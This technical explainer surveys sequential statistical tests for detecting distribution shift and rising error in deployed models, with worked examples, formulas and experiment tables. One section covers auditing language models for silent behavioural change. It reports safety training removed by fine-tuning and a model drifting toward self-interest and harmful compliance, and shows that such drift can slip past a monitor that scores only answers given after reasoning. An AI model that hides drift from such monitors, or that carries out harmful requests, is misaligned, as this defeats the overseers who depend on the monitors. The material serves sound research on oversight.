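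Free text often has no natural number to watch. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no universal score exists, but that an operator can often summarise a complicated system as a sequence of scores and run a sequential test on them. Choosing the summary is difficult. A narrow score, such as the share of restaurant reviews that mention parking, reacts quickly to one change and misses the others. A broad score, such as a review's distance from the average review, reacts to many changes but only weakly to each.

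### Learning the score from the stream

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* avoids choosing a score in advance by learning one while the monitor runs. A score trained to tell recent cases from older ones depends on their order, so conformal p-values computed from it would no longer be independent. The method therefore replaces ranks with a direct comparison against a small calibration set.

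Before each new item arrives, the bettor does the following:

1. It turns every past item into a list of numbers, for example an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It guesses when the change happened, by finding the point in the stream where the average before and the average after differ most, with an allowance for the sizes of the two groups.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the items before that point from the items after it. The classifier's output f, between 0 and 1, is the score, and a high value means that an item looks like the later ones.

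When the new item x arrives, the bettor's return is

r = f(x) − (average of f over the calibration set),

and the evidence M, which starts at 0, becomes

M ← (1 + M) × (1 + 0.5 × r).

For example, if M is 40, the new item scores 0.8 and the calibration average is 0.3, then M rises to (40 + 1) × 1.25 = 51.25. The added 1 is a new stake on the possibility that the change begins with this item. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, M grows on average by only this stake of 1 per item. With an alarm threshold of 300, the expected wait for a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least 300 items. This guarantee doesn't limit the chance of ever having a false alarm.

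The bets are fair only if the bettor fixes f before seeing x. Given the past, f is then a fixed function, and without a shift a new item scores the same on average as any other item from the old process. The expected return is therefore zero, no matter how the bettor chose f. If x were in the training data, the classifier would learn to label it "after", so x would tend to outscore the calibration items and M would grow even without a shift. For the same reason, the classifier must never train on the calibration set.

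The calibration average only approximates the true average under the old process, which leaves a gap in the guarantee. The paper proves that the guarantee holds in the limit as the calibration set grows, if the classifiers come from a family that isn't too flexible and other conditions are met. The theorem gives no figure for any particular set size. In simulations with 2,000 unshifted streams per setting, a calibration set of 30 was enough for target average run lengths of up to 10,000, but a set of 10 fell short at 10,000.

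### Tests on reviews, birds and clinical notes

The researchers tried several kinds of learned score. One used embeddings. For another, a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, suggested yes/no questions about the items and answered them, and the classifier used the answers as its input. An ensemble averaged the evidence from these two. The table shows which was fastest and the median cost of the language-model calls per stream.

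| Stream | Change | Fastest learned monitor | Cost of the question-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions | $2.26 |
| Seabird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble | $3.42 |
| Seabird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble | $1.64 |
| Clinicians' edits to AI-written notes | The vendor updates the AI scribe | Ensemble and embeddings | $13.59 |

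On the reviews, the question-based monitor soon arrived at questions about ambiance. It was only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the true direction of the shift in advance. The ensemble came second.

The clinical notes came from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after the update. All the learned monitors were much faster than the fixed ones. The questions also gave the hospital's staff an idea of what had changed. In one stream, the share of AI drafts with unnecessary material, such as introductory sentences, fell from 93% to 60%. The monitor raised an alarm even though this shift was an improvement.

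The comparison put the fixed scores at some disadvantage. They ran as conformal martingales with only 15 calibration items in the comparison set, plus the 50 unshifted items that opened each review and bird stream. After 65 shifted items, half of the comparison set was shifted, so the evidence faded quickly. This may partly explain why a fixed score aimed at ambiance was slow on the reviews. But the monitor given the true direction had the same disadvantage and still did well, so the researchers' wording of "ambiance" probably mattered too.

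The researchers left monitors that used a language model out of the false-alarm checks on real data because of the cost. They argue that their guarantee still applies to these monitors, since the language model affects only which features the classifier uses. But the guarantee requires the language model to stay the same. If the provider silently updates it, its answers to the questions may change even though the items have not.

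### A fixed score or a learned one

A fixed score can start betting on the first case and is hard to beat if the operator has guessed the failure correctly. A learned score needs some shifted cases before it can recognise them. It also needs a burn-in period without bets, which lasted 30 items in the review and bird experiments and 75 in the clinical one. Those streams had only 50 or 100 items before the change, so they don't show how a learned score would perform after months without a shift.

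Averaging the evidence from a fixed function and a learned one protects against choosing the wrong kind, and it keeps the guarantee if both are used in the same test against the calibration set. In the worst case, one of them is useless and the other needs twice as much evidence to raise an alarm, which takes about seven extra items if its evidence grows by 10% per item. For the running example, a score based on the classifier's errors is the natural fixed choice wherever labels arrive in time. A learned score is more useful for the free text in a patient's record, where nobody can list in advance everything that might change.

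### Testing whether a language model has changed

So far the model has stayed the same while its inputs changed. The provider of a language model behind an API may also change the model without changing its name. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a sequential test for this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The auditor sends each prompt to both the approved version and the current one, and a scoring program rates both outputs from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. Since both versions get the same prompts, a change in what users ask cannot cause an alarm.

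If b is the approved version's score and b′ the current version's, each prompt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network, with outputs between −1/2 and 1/2, that the bettor trains on earlier batches to tell the two versions' scores apart. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor accepts, measured as the biggest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any such network could produce. If the true difference is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bettor therefore cannot expect to gain, and the usual alarm level of 20 applies.

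Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs, and the more altered ones with fewer prompts. When they compared each model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

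They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics or translation. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the difference they measured between runs of the same model with different sampling settings. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five versions in every run. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

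The tolerance is hard to interpret, though. The measured difference between two models kept growing as the network saw more data, so 0.0038 means little without the network and sample size used to obtain it. The test also reacts to improvements. In a translation experiment, it flagged a switch to a better model after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change behaviour only on rare inputs, and that nobody has a reliable score for traits such as deception.

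An auditor who no longer has access to the old version can use a fixed set of test items. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitors a language model that grades other systems' outputs. The model regularly regrades items that people have already graded, and the bettor wagers that the gap between its grades and the human ones has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the test detected the change in all 60 runs. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector that Li had tuned to the same false-alarm budget, detected it in only 8%. An ordinary test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of the streams with no change.

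Much cheaper prompts are enough if the goal is only to detect whether the model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model's two most likely next tokens are tied, so that a tiny change in the model makes one more likely than the other. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones. It is very sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the change matters.

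Even a score that measures something important can miss a change if it is too broad. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and checked for drift with a non-sequential test. The models became more self-interested and more willing to carry out harmful requests, but in a preliminary run, a single score averaged over seven traits did not change.

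One of the two models can reason before it answers, and this setting also affected the results. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. A monitor that scores only answers given after reasoning could therefore raise no alarm until someone turned reasoning off to save money.

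## Testing whether error has risen beyond a tolerance

Most of the tests so far can raise an alarm whether or not a change does any damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead compare two risks, a risk being the model's expected loss. The source risk is the expected loss on the process behind the calibration data, and the target risk is the expected loss on the cases that now arrive. The null hypothesis is

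target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance.

In the running example, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate among the classifier's answers. Other losses work if they have an upper limit, such as one that penalises a missed tumour more than a false positive. Without a limit, a very rare mistake with a huge loss could account for most of the risk yet never appear in the sample.

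### Two bounds and an alarm line

The operator knows neither risk exactly, so the test works with a confidence bound on each:

1. Before deployment, the operator uses labelled source cases to calculate an upper bound U on the source risk. The chance that U is too low is at most δ_S.
2. During deployment, the operator recalculates a lower bound L(t) on the target risk after each new labelled case or batch. These bounds form a confidence sequence, so the chance that any of them is ever too high is at most δ_T.
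3. The alarm goes off as soon as L(t) > U + tolerance.

To prove that false alarms are rare, suppose that the null hypothesis is true and both bounds hold. Then at every time t,

L(t) ≤ target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance ≤ U + tolerance,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the bounds to fail, which has a probability of at most δ_S + δ_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically split the budget equally, so an operator who accepts a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm gives 2.5% to each bound.

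The operator can't use the running example's 1,000 calibration cases for the first step, because the threshold was chosen to bring the error rate on those cases to 10%. Suppose the operator labels another 1,000 answered cases and finds 100 wrong answers. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a source sample of this size needed a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, which would put U at 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line is 17.5%.

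However, the operator wanted an alarm for any error rate above 15%. Suppose the rate rises to 16% and stays there. An alarm would require the lower bound to exceed 17.5%, which would put it above the true rate. The chance of that is at most 2.5% over the whole life of the monitor. More labels from the new data don't help, because they only bring the lower bound closer to 16%.

Labeling more source cases lowers the alarm line, but slowly. With 10,000 labeled source cases instead of 1,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points and the alarm line falls to 15.8%. The test could then in principle detect a rise to 16%, but distinguishing 16% from 15.8% would take several hundred thousand new labels.

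Another option is a fixed limit, such as an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%, which Podkopaev and Ramdas mention as an easy variation. With a fixed limit of 15%, the operator needs no upper bound on the source risk and can use the whole 5% for the lower bound. But the test then no longer checks whether error has risen. If the classifier's true error rate was 13% from the first day, it can rise only two points before reaching the limit. The operator can also set the tolerance as a proportion of the source risk. If the target risk may be up to 1.5 times the source risk, the limit is again 15%, but the alarm line is 1.5 × 12.5% = 18.75%, because the factor of 1.5 also multiplies the margin in the upper bound.

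The same gap makes false alarms very rare when nothing has changed. The 5% limit on false alarms must hold even when a shift raises the error right up to the tolerance. If the error stays at 10%, the lower bound would have to exceed it by more than 7 points to trigger an alarm, which is far less likely.

### Hoeffding, empirical-Bernstein and betting bounds

The size of the margin depends on the method used to calculate it. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

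√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

for n cases. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.025, this is 4.3 points. The margin is wide because it allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5. If 10% of answers are wrong, the standard deviation is only 0.3. A bound that took this into account could be about 40% narrower, at roughly 2.6 points.

Empirical-Bernstein bounds adapt to the variance of the losses by estimating it from the data. Betting bounds also adapt to it, because the bettor can safely stake more when the losses vary little. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, both methods bounded the source risk much more tightly than Hoeffding's did.

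The researchers compared the bounds on a classifier for two overlapping classes. The source and target differed in the share of one class, and the classifier's error rate, about 13% on the source, rose with that share. They tried 20 shares, with up to 2,000 new labels in each run and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The betting bounds detected more of the harmful shifts than the other bounds did, and needed the fewest labels.

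In these simulations, the error rate changes once and then stays constant. If it keeps changing, there is no single target risk, so Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use the running risk, the average of the expected losses over all cases since monitoring began. The null hypothesis is then that the running risk never exceeds the source risk plus the tolerance.

The betting bound is not valid for the running risk. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 5,000 answers and 15% for the next 5,000, so that the running risk never exceeds 10%. A bettor playing against the hypothesis that the rate is 10% could stake nothing during the first half and bet that answers will be wrong during the second. Their wealth would grow enormously, and the bound would wrongly rule out 10% as too low.

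The sequential versions of the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use have a related problem because they give smaller weights to the losses from later cases. This is harmless if the risk is constant, but under drift the bounds apply to a weighted average that favours the early cases.

The bound that remains valid is the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, restate before extending the test to streams with few labels. It uses two running totals:

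- S, the sum of each loss minus its expected value, which nobody can observe;
- V, the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it, which the operator can calculate.

For any fixed λ between 0 and 1, the quantity

exp(λS − ψ(λ)V), with ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ,

behaves like the wealth of a bettor who breaks even or loses on average. So does a mixture of these quantities over many values of λ. By Ville's inequality, the mixture stays below 1/δ_T forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ_T. Let u(V) be the largest S for which it is still below that level. Then

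running risk ≥ average loss so far − u(V)/t.

This works under drift because each λ stays the same throughout the stream, so every case has the same weight in S and the expected losses add up to t times the running risk.

| Bound | Adapts to the variance | Valid if the target risk is constant | Valid for the running risk under drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, sequential version | No | Yes | No |
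| Empirical-Bernstein, weighted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Betting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Empirical-Bernstein, conjugate mixture | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The extra validity loosens the bound only slightly. On data without drift, the betting bound was tighter than the conjugate mixture only for small samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a betting bound for the source, where the sample is fixed and comes from one process, and the conjugate mixture for the target. In a simulation of drift, they changed the class shares every 200 cases, raising the error rate in steps from about 13% to 29%, and the test consistently detected the harmful rise.

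### How the running average hides a late change

The running risk gives the first case as much weight as the latest. This dilutes any change that comes late. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 10% for 10,000 answers and then jumps to 30%. After n more answers, the running risk is

(0.1 × 10,000 + 0.3 × n) / (10,000 + n),

which reaches the alarm line of 17.5% when n is 6,000. By then, the classifier has given 1,800 wrong answers since the jump. The alarm itself comes well over 1,000 answers later still, because the lower bound is about a percentage point below the average at that stage. If the error rate had been 30% from the first day, an alarm would have taken only about 200 answers.

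The delay grows in proportion to the quiet period, so after 100,000 quiet answers the average would need 60,000 more to reach the line. Smaller jumps take much longer. After 10,000 quiet answers and a jump to 20%, the average needs 30,000 more.

For part of this time, the test raises no alarm because its null hypothesis is still true. The running risk passes 15% only 3,333 answers after the jump. An alarm before then would count as false, even though 30% of new answers are wrong. Better bounds can't remove this delay, because it comes from testing the running risk. Restarting the test at intervals catches late changes sooner, but it also changes what the false-alarm guarantee covers.

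A bound on the recent risk avoids the dilution by leaving out old cases, though it also loses their evidence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) bounds the average risk in the current window of data, using labels for a random sample of the window. Its upper bound certifies that the recent risk is acceptable, but the same construction can give a lower bound for an alarm. Each window needs its own share of the permitted error, and check number t gets a share proportional to 1/t², as in the slower of the Bonferroni schemes above. With a total permitted error of 5%, 200 labels per window and Hoeffding's inequality, the margin would be 9 points at the first check, 18 at the hundredth and 21 at the thousandth.

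### Damaged digits and foggy photographs

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on two standard collections of artificially damaged images. For MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a small neural network on clean digits and set a tolerance of 10 points of error. They fed it clean or damaged digits in batches of 50 and repeated each experiment 50 times.

Clean digits caused no alarm. Of the corruptions tested, which included motion blur and a zigzag line drawn across the digit, only "translate" was consistently harmful. It moves the digit within the frame and is arguably the least disturbing to a human reader, so an operator judging the shifts by eye would probably have worried about the wrong ones. Five different networks were trained to check that the result was not specific to one network, and all five gave the same result.

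The second experiment monitored a model that gives a list of labels instead of a single answer. The loss was 1 if the list missed the true label and 0 otherwise, so the risk was the miscoverage rate, the share of lists that missed the true label. The model's underlying network classified about 80% of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The researchers used 1,000 labelled photographs to set the lists' length so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of lists would miss the true label. They used another 1,000 to calculate the upper bound on the source risk, and treated a drop in coverage of more than 5 percentage points as harmful.

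They then added fog to the photographs at three levels of severity. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. When they rebuilt the lists to miss at most 5% of true labels, the lists became longer and fog reduced coverage less, but the thickest fog still set off the alarm.

Lighter fog seemed benign partly because the lists grew. A less confident model includes more labels, which protects its coverage but makes its output less useful. Monitoring miscoverage alone cannot detect that loss. Similarly, the classifier in the running example could keep a 10% error rate among the cases it answers while passing most cases to a person, so the operator should also track the share of cases it answers.

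### Testing the risk at every step

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the stricter hypothesis that the risk is at most a fixed limit ε at every step. After the jump from 10% to 30%, this hypothesis is false from the next answer. The hypothesis doesn't involve the source risk, so the test needs no source margin. The test also doesn't require the cases to be independent of each other.

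The bettor's wealth M starts at 1, and each loss z multiplies it by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ, between 0 and 1/ε, is the stake that the bettor chooses before seeing z. If the risk is at most ε at every step, no choice of stakes can make money on average, and the usual alarm level of 1/δ applies. The trick of betting only during the bad half of the stream is legitimate here, since a bad half is exactly what the hypothesis rules out.

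A late change can still take a long time to detect. Suppose the limit is 15% and the bettor always uses λ = 1. A wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a right one by 0.85. Starting from 1, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 40 answers at an error rate of 30%. But 10,000 answers at an error rate of 10% shrink the wealth so much that recovering the loss would take about 12,000 answers at 30%, twice as long as the running risk took to reach its alarm line. Timans and colleagues derive the general pattern, in which the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time before the change.

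They reduce the losses by adapting the stake. If m and s² are the mean and variance of the past losses, the bettor stakes

λ = (m − ε) / (s² + (m − ε)²),

but never less than 0 or more than 1/(2ε). While the average loss is below the limit, the bettor stakes nothing and keeps the money. However, this lets the dilution back in. If m is the average over the whole stream, it takes 3,333 answers at 30% to pass 15%, and until then the bettor doesn't bet. If m covers only the last 200 answers, it passes 15% after about 50. Using a window to choose the stake is safe, because the stake still depends only on the past.

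The researchers tested this on three streams, with a limit of 10% on both the risk and the false-alarm probability. In the first, an image classifier had to flag photographs of house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, and the share of house numbers rose in steps. The second used satellite images from 2013 to 2017 and a classifier trained on earlier years, and the third used records from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. The risk in the last two was the miscoverage rate of prediction sets.

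They monitored many thresholds for each model at once. The table shows the mean delay, in time steps of one case each, for three methods: raising the alarm when the plain average loss exceeds 10%, the adaptive betting just described, and a betting version of the empirical-Bernstein bound. The fourth column shows the share of thresholds for which the plain average raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs.

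| Stream | Cases used | Plain average: delay | Plain average: thresholds with too many false alarms | Adaptive betting: delay | Empirical-Bernstein: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | All | 408 | 4% | 563 | 807 |
| House numbers | Last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | All | 166 | 2% | 262 | 324 |
| Satellite images | Last 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 | 334 |
| Ship's turbine | All | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 | 3,527 |
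| Ship's turbine | Last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 1,077 |

The two betting methods had no false alarms in these experiments, although the limit allowed a rate of up to 10%. A window of 50 cases cut the delay of adaptive betting by nearly three quarters on the turbine data, which had the longest stream, but by much less on the satellite images. The plain average looks fast partly because an alarm before the real violation counts as a negative delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different test, which compares a confidence bound with the risk limit, so the table does not show that tracking the running risk causes false alarms.

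When an operator tests many thresholds in parallel, the test rejects those whose risk has exceeded the limit as the stream goes on, and the operator can see which ones are left. If none are left, changing the threshold is no longer enough and the model itself needs an update. But a threshold may remain only because the evidence against it is still weak. The false-alarm guarantee also applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever remaining threshold looks best.

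An operator can test whether the average error stays below a limit or, more strictly, whether the error stays below a limit at every step. Suppose the error rate is 20% every Monday and 8% on other days. The weekly average is below 10%, but the error exceeds a per-step limit of 15% every Monday. An operator who can tolerate bad Mondays should test the average, but if a single bad day can do serious harm, the limit has to hold at every step.

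### Testing the model's probabilities

Whether the classifier answers depends on its confidence, so the operator may want to know when that confidence stops being reliable, even if the error rate has not yet changed much. The operator can keep the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas but change the loss to the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried this loss, and again needed fewer labels to detect stronger harmful shifts.

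The expected Brier score is the calibration error, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus a term for how well the predictions separate likely cases from unlikely ones. It can therefore rise because the cases have become harder, even if the probabilities are as well calibrated as before.

Farran's PITMonitor checks only calibration. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 and the outcome is 110, the PIT is 0.84. A perfectly calibrated model has PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is overconfident, too many outcomes fall in the tails of its predictions, so the PITs pile up near 0 and 1.

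PITMonitor's null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be the even one. A model that has always been overconfident in the same way raises no alarm. In effect, this is a conformal test of exchangeability with the PIT as the score, and it has no tolerance. The monitor bets with a histogram of past p-values, much like the plug-in martingale. After each bet, it updates its evidence M, which starts at 0, by

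M ← payout × (M + 1/(t(t + 1))).

The added term is a new stake on the change beginning at case t. The stakes add up to 1 however long the stream, so an alarm threshold of 20 keeps the probability of ever having a false alarm within 5%. The learned monitor in the previous section added a full unit at every item, so it could guarantee only a long average wait before a false alarm.

The drawback is that late stakes are tiny. At case 2,500, the new stake is about one six-millionth of a unit, and it would have to grow 125 million-fold to raise an alarm by itself.

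After an alarm, PITMonitor also estimates when the change began. For every possible starting point, it calculates how much better a non-uniform distribution fits the p-values after that point than a uniform one does. It then picks the point with the strongest evidence.

Farran compared PITMonitor with ADWIN and six other drift detectors on three kinds of drift, with 2,500 cases after the change began. The model was a neural network that predicted a number and its uncertainty.

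| Drift | Mean delay, PITMonitor | Mean delay, ADWIN | Mean error in PITMonitor's estimate of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, all inputs affected | 77 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Gradual, all inputs affected | 189 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 | 1,839 |

PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams under each of the three kinds of drift. The other 3.8% had already ended in a false alarm, so it detected the change in every stream that was still running when the drift began.

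The local drift, which at first affected only some regions of the inputs, took 25 times as long to detect as the abrupt one. Most predictions were still as well calibrated as before, so the PITs hardly changed and evidence built up slowly. On average, the alarm came in the last third of the period after the change. The estimated start of the drift was also far off, because the estimate is based on the strongest change rather than the first. In a separate check with three stages of increasing severity, the estimate was closer to the most severe stage than to the true start in 96% of runs. An operator who used this estimate to choose which past answers to review would miss many of the early bad ones.

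PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so the operator has to look at the histogram of PITs to see whether calibration got better or worse. Farran warns that it may entirely miss a change that follows a long stable period, because its histogram adapts slowly and the shifted cases gradually come to look normal.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, splits calibration into two parts that call for different repairs. A mortgage lender predicts which borrowers will repay their loans early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance and all the predicted probabilities become too low, although the model may still be right about which borrowers are the likeliest to leave. Xu describes this with the formula

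log-odds of early repayment = α + β × predicted log-odds.

A fall in interest rates mainly changes the level α, which is easy to reset. A change in the slope β means that the model's scores have become more or less informative.

To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and bets only on which loans they were. Suppose two loans have predicted log-odds of −3 and −4, and exactly one borrower repays. The chance that it was the first is

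e^(−3β) / (e^(−3β) + e^(−4β)),

since the factor e^α appears in every term and cancels. This is 73% if the slope is 1 and 62% if it is 0.5, whatever the level. A wave of refinancing therefore can't cause an alarm about the slope.

The alarm line for the slope is built like the one in the running example. Xu estimated a starting slope of 0.759, took the lower confidence limit of 0.746, and subtracted a tolerance of 0.10 to get 0.646. On loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac between January 2016 and August 2025, the evidence that the slope was below this line never reached the alarm threshold of 20, either for a model that was new each year or for one frozen in 2015. The monitor for the level reached 20 in January 2018 for both. Another rule, which tests for any change in the slope with no tolerance, raised an alarm for the frozen model in April 2018. That model's slope had probably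 fallen, but by less than Xu had decided in advance to treat as harmful.

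## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Exchangeability tests also raise alarms over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that these alarms cause delays and make the model more expensive to run.

One of the paper's examples has two classes of points, each forming a round cluster with a standard deviation of 1. Class 1 makes up 70% of the data at calibration and 30% later. If the cluster centres are 4 apart, this change raises the error of the best classifier for the old data only from about 2% to 3%. If the centres are 2 apart, the error rises from 14% to 22%. A test based only on class frequencies would produce the same evidence in both cases.

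Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a score that reflects the model's mistakes, but it did not solve this problem.

### Five simulated streams

Their score is one minus the total probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one, so a low score marks an unusual example. With two classes, the score is 1 when the classifier is right and lower when it is wrong. They bet on the p-values with the simple mixture of power bets.

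The cluster centres were 2 apart, and the classifier was the best one for data with 25% of cases in class 1. Its error on such data is 12.7%, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a shift becomes harmful when the error exceeds 17.7%. The table shows the five streams, each simulated 50 times. The error rates follow from the class shares.

| Stream | Share of class 1 | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
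| Harmful, cold start | 75% from the first case | 26% throughout | Wealth did not grow |
| Harmful, warm start | 25% for 100 cases, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | Only a small fraction of runs raised an alarm |
| Slow and benign | 10% to 45%, rising 5 points every 75 cases | 9% to 18% | No consistent detection |
| Slow and harmful | 50% to 85%, rising 5 points every 75 cases | 19% to 29% | Wealth paths similar to those in the benign stream |
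| Sharp and harmful | 10% to 90%, rising 20 points every 150 cases | 9% to 30% | Consistent alarms |

In the cold start, the data were bad from the beginning but did not change. They were exchangeable, so the bettor could not expect to profit.

The two slow streams are the strongest evidence for the objection. One stayed within the tolerance until its last step, where the error was 18.0%, while the other exceeded the tolerance from its first case. Yet the bettor's wealth behaved much the same in both, because the error rose by 9.3 points in each and the bettor compared each case only with earlier cases from the same stream. The evidence therefore depended on the rise in error, not on its starting level. Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that it is hard to build an interpretable measure of harm into a conformal martingale, even with a score that tracks performance.

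### Reweighting the calibration cases

WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, keeps the conformal martingale but changes its null hypothesis. The new null allows the mix of inputs to change, as long as the operator can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration cases.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 calibration cases come from older patients and 200 from younger ones, and a higher score means a stranger case. If 30% of the older patients' cases and 10% of the younger patients' cases score above 0.6, that makes 240 + 20 = 260 cases, so a new case with a score of 0.6 gets an ordinary p-value of about 0.26.

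Now the stream shifts to equal numbers of older and younger patients. Only 20% of new cases score above 0.6, so p-values below 0.26 are too rare. The Simple Jumper can exploit this and eventually raise an alarm, even though the cases have only become easier.

WATCH weights each calibration case by the density ratio,

r(x) = (how common input x is now) / (how common it was at calibration).

The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an older patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a younger one. The 240 older cases now count as 150 and the 20 younger ones as 50, so the weighted p-value is 200/1,000 = 0.20. This matches the share of new cases above 0.6, and the bettor no longer has an advantage.

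If a new strain then raises the share of younger patients scoring above 0.6 from 10% to 40%, the share among all new cases becomes 35%. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the weighted p-value for a score of 0.6 stays 0.20. Small p-values are now too common, so the wealth grows.

In general, the weighted p-value is

p = (weight of the cases with higher scores + θ × weight of the cases with equal scores) / total weight.

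The new case counts as one of the equal scores, with its own weight r(x). If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The true density ratio is unknown, so WATCH estimates it by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs. If the training data has equal numbers of both, a probability of 0.8 that an input is recent gives it a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The null hypothesis therefore has two parts: labels still depend on inputs as they did before, and the inputs have changed exactly as the estimated weights describe. An alarm is evidence that at least one part is false.

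### What the guarantee needs

Even with perfect weights, the p-values are independent only if each new case does not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic. The revised paper includes a counterexample with three observations that are each 0 or 1. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who then buys the ticket that pays 1.5 − p gains 8.3% on average, although nothing is wrong. The condition holds for the covariate shifts that WATCH allows, because the cases are independent.

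As a practical shortcut, WATCH stops adding new cases to the calibration set once the weighting begins. This makes its p-values dependent, as any fixed set would. A fresh calibration set for every new case would restore the guarantee, but few operators have that many labels. The alternative is to assume that the calibration set is large enough for its scores to match their true distribution. An alarm can therefore also result from a calibration set that is too small.

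### Diagnosing the cause

WATCH runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. Its score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, much like the distance score in the wine experiment. The main martingale gives every calibration case the same weight until the input martingale's wealth passes a preset level, and then it starts using unequal weights. Together, the two martingales then suggest what has happened.

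A mild covariate shift makes the input martingale grow but not the main one. Prinster and colleagues simulated such a shift with the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US dataset on healthcare costs, and a neural network whose prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the first 500 of 3,000 test cases, they began sampling younger and better-educated patients more often. The ordinary intervals became wider than necessary and contained the true value more than 90% of the time, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept to the 90% target and raised no alarm. The results were similar when a bike-hire dataset shifted to colder, windier days.

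In an extreme covariate shift, both martingales grow, because no weighting of the old cases can make them resemble the new ones. In a concept shift, the main martingale grows while the input martingale stays low. The researchers created concept shifts by changing labels according to the values of certain inputs. Both martingales behaved as expected in all three situations, but the published curves average 200 runs, so they do not show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

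The diagnosis cannot distinguish an extreme covariate shift from a concept shift that coincides with a change in the inputs. Suppose the new strain appears just as more children come to the hospital. Both martingales grow, so the rule indicates an extreme covariate shift. An operator who responded only by collecting data from a wider range of patients might not notice that the same symptoms now carry a different risk.

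The rule can also make the opposite mistake and suggest a concept shift when every input still has the same label. In the earlier example, the classifier is always right on group A and always wrong on group B, so errors triple if group B grows from 10% to 30% of the inputs. If the inputs in both groups are equally close to their nearest neighbours, the distance score does not change, so the input martingale stays low and the weighting never starts. The main martingale still grows because of the extra errors, and the rule suggests a concept shift.

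### Fewer needless alarms

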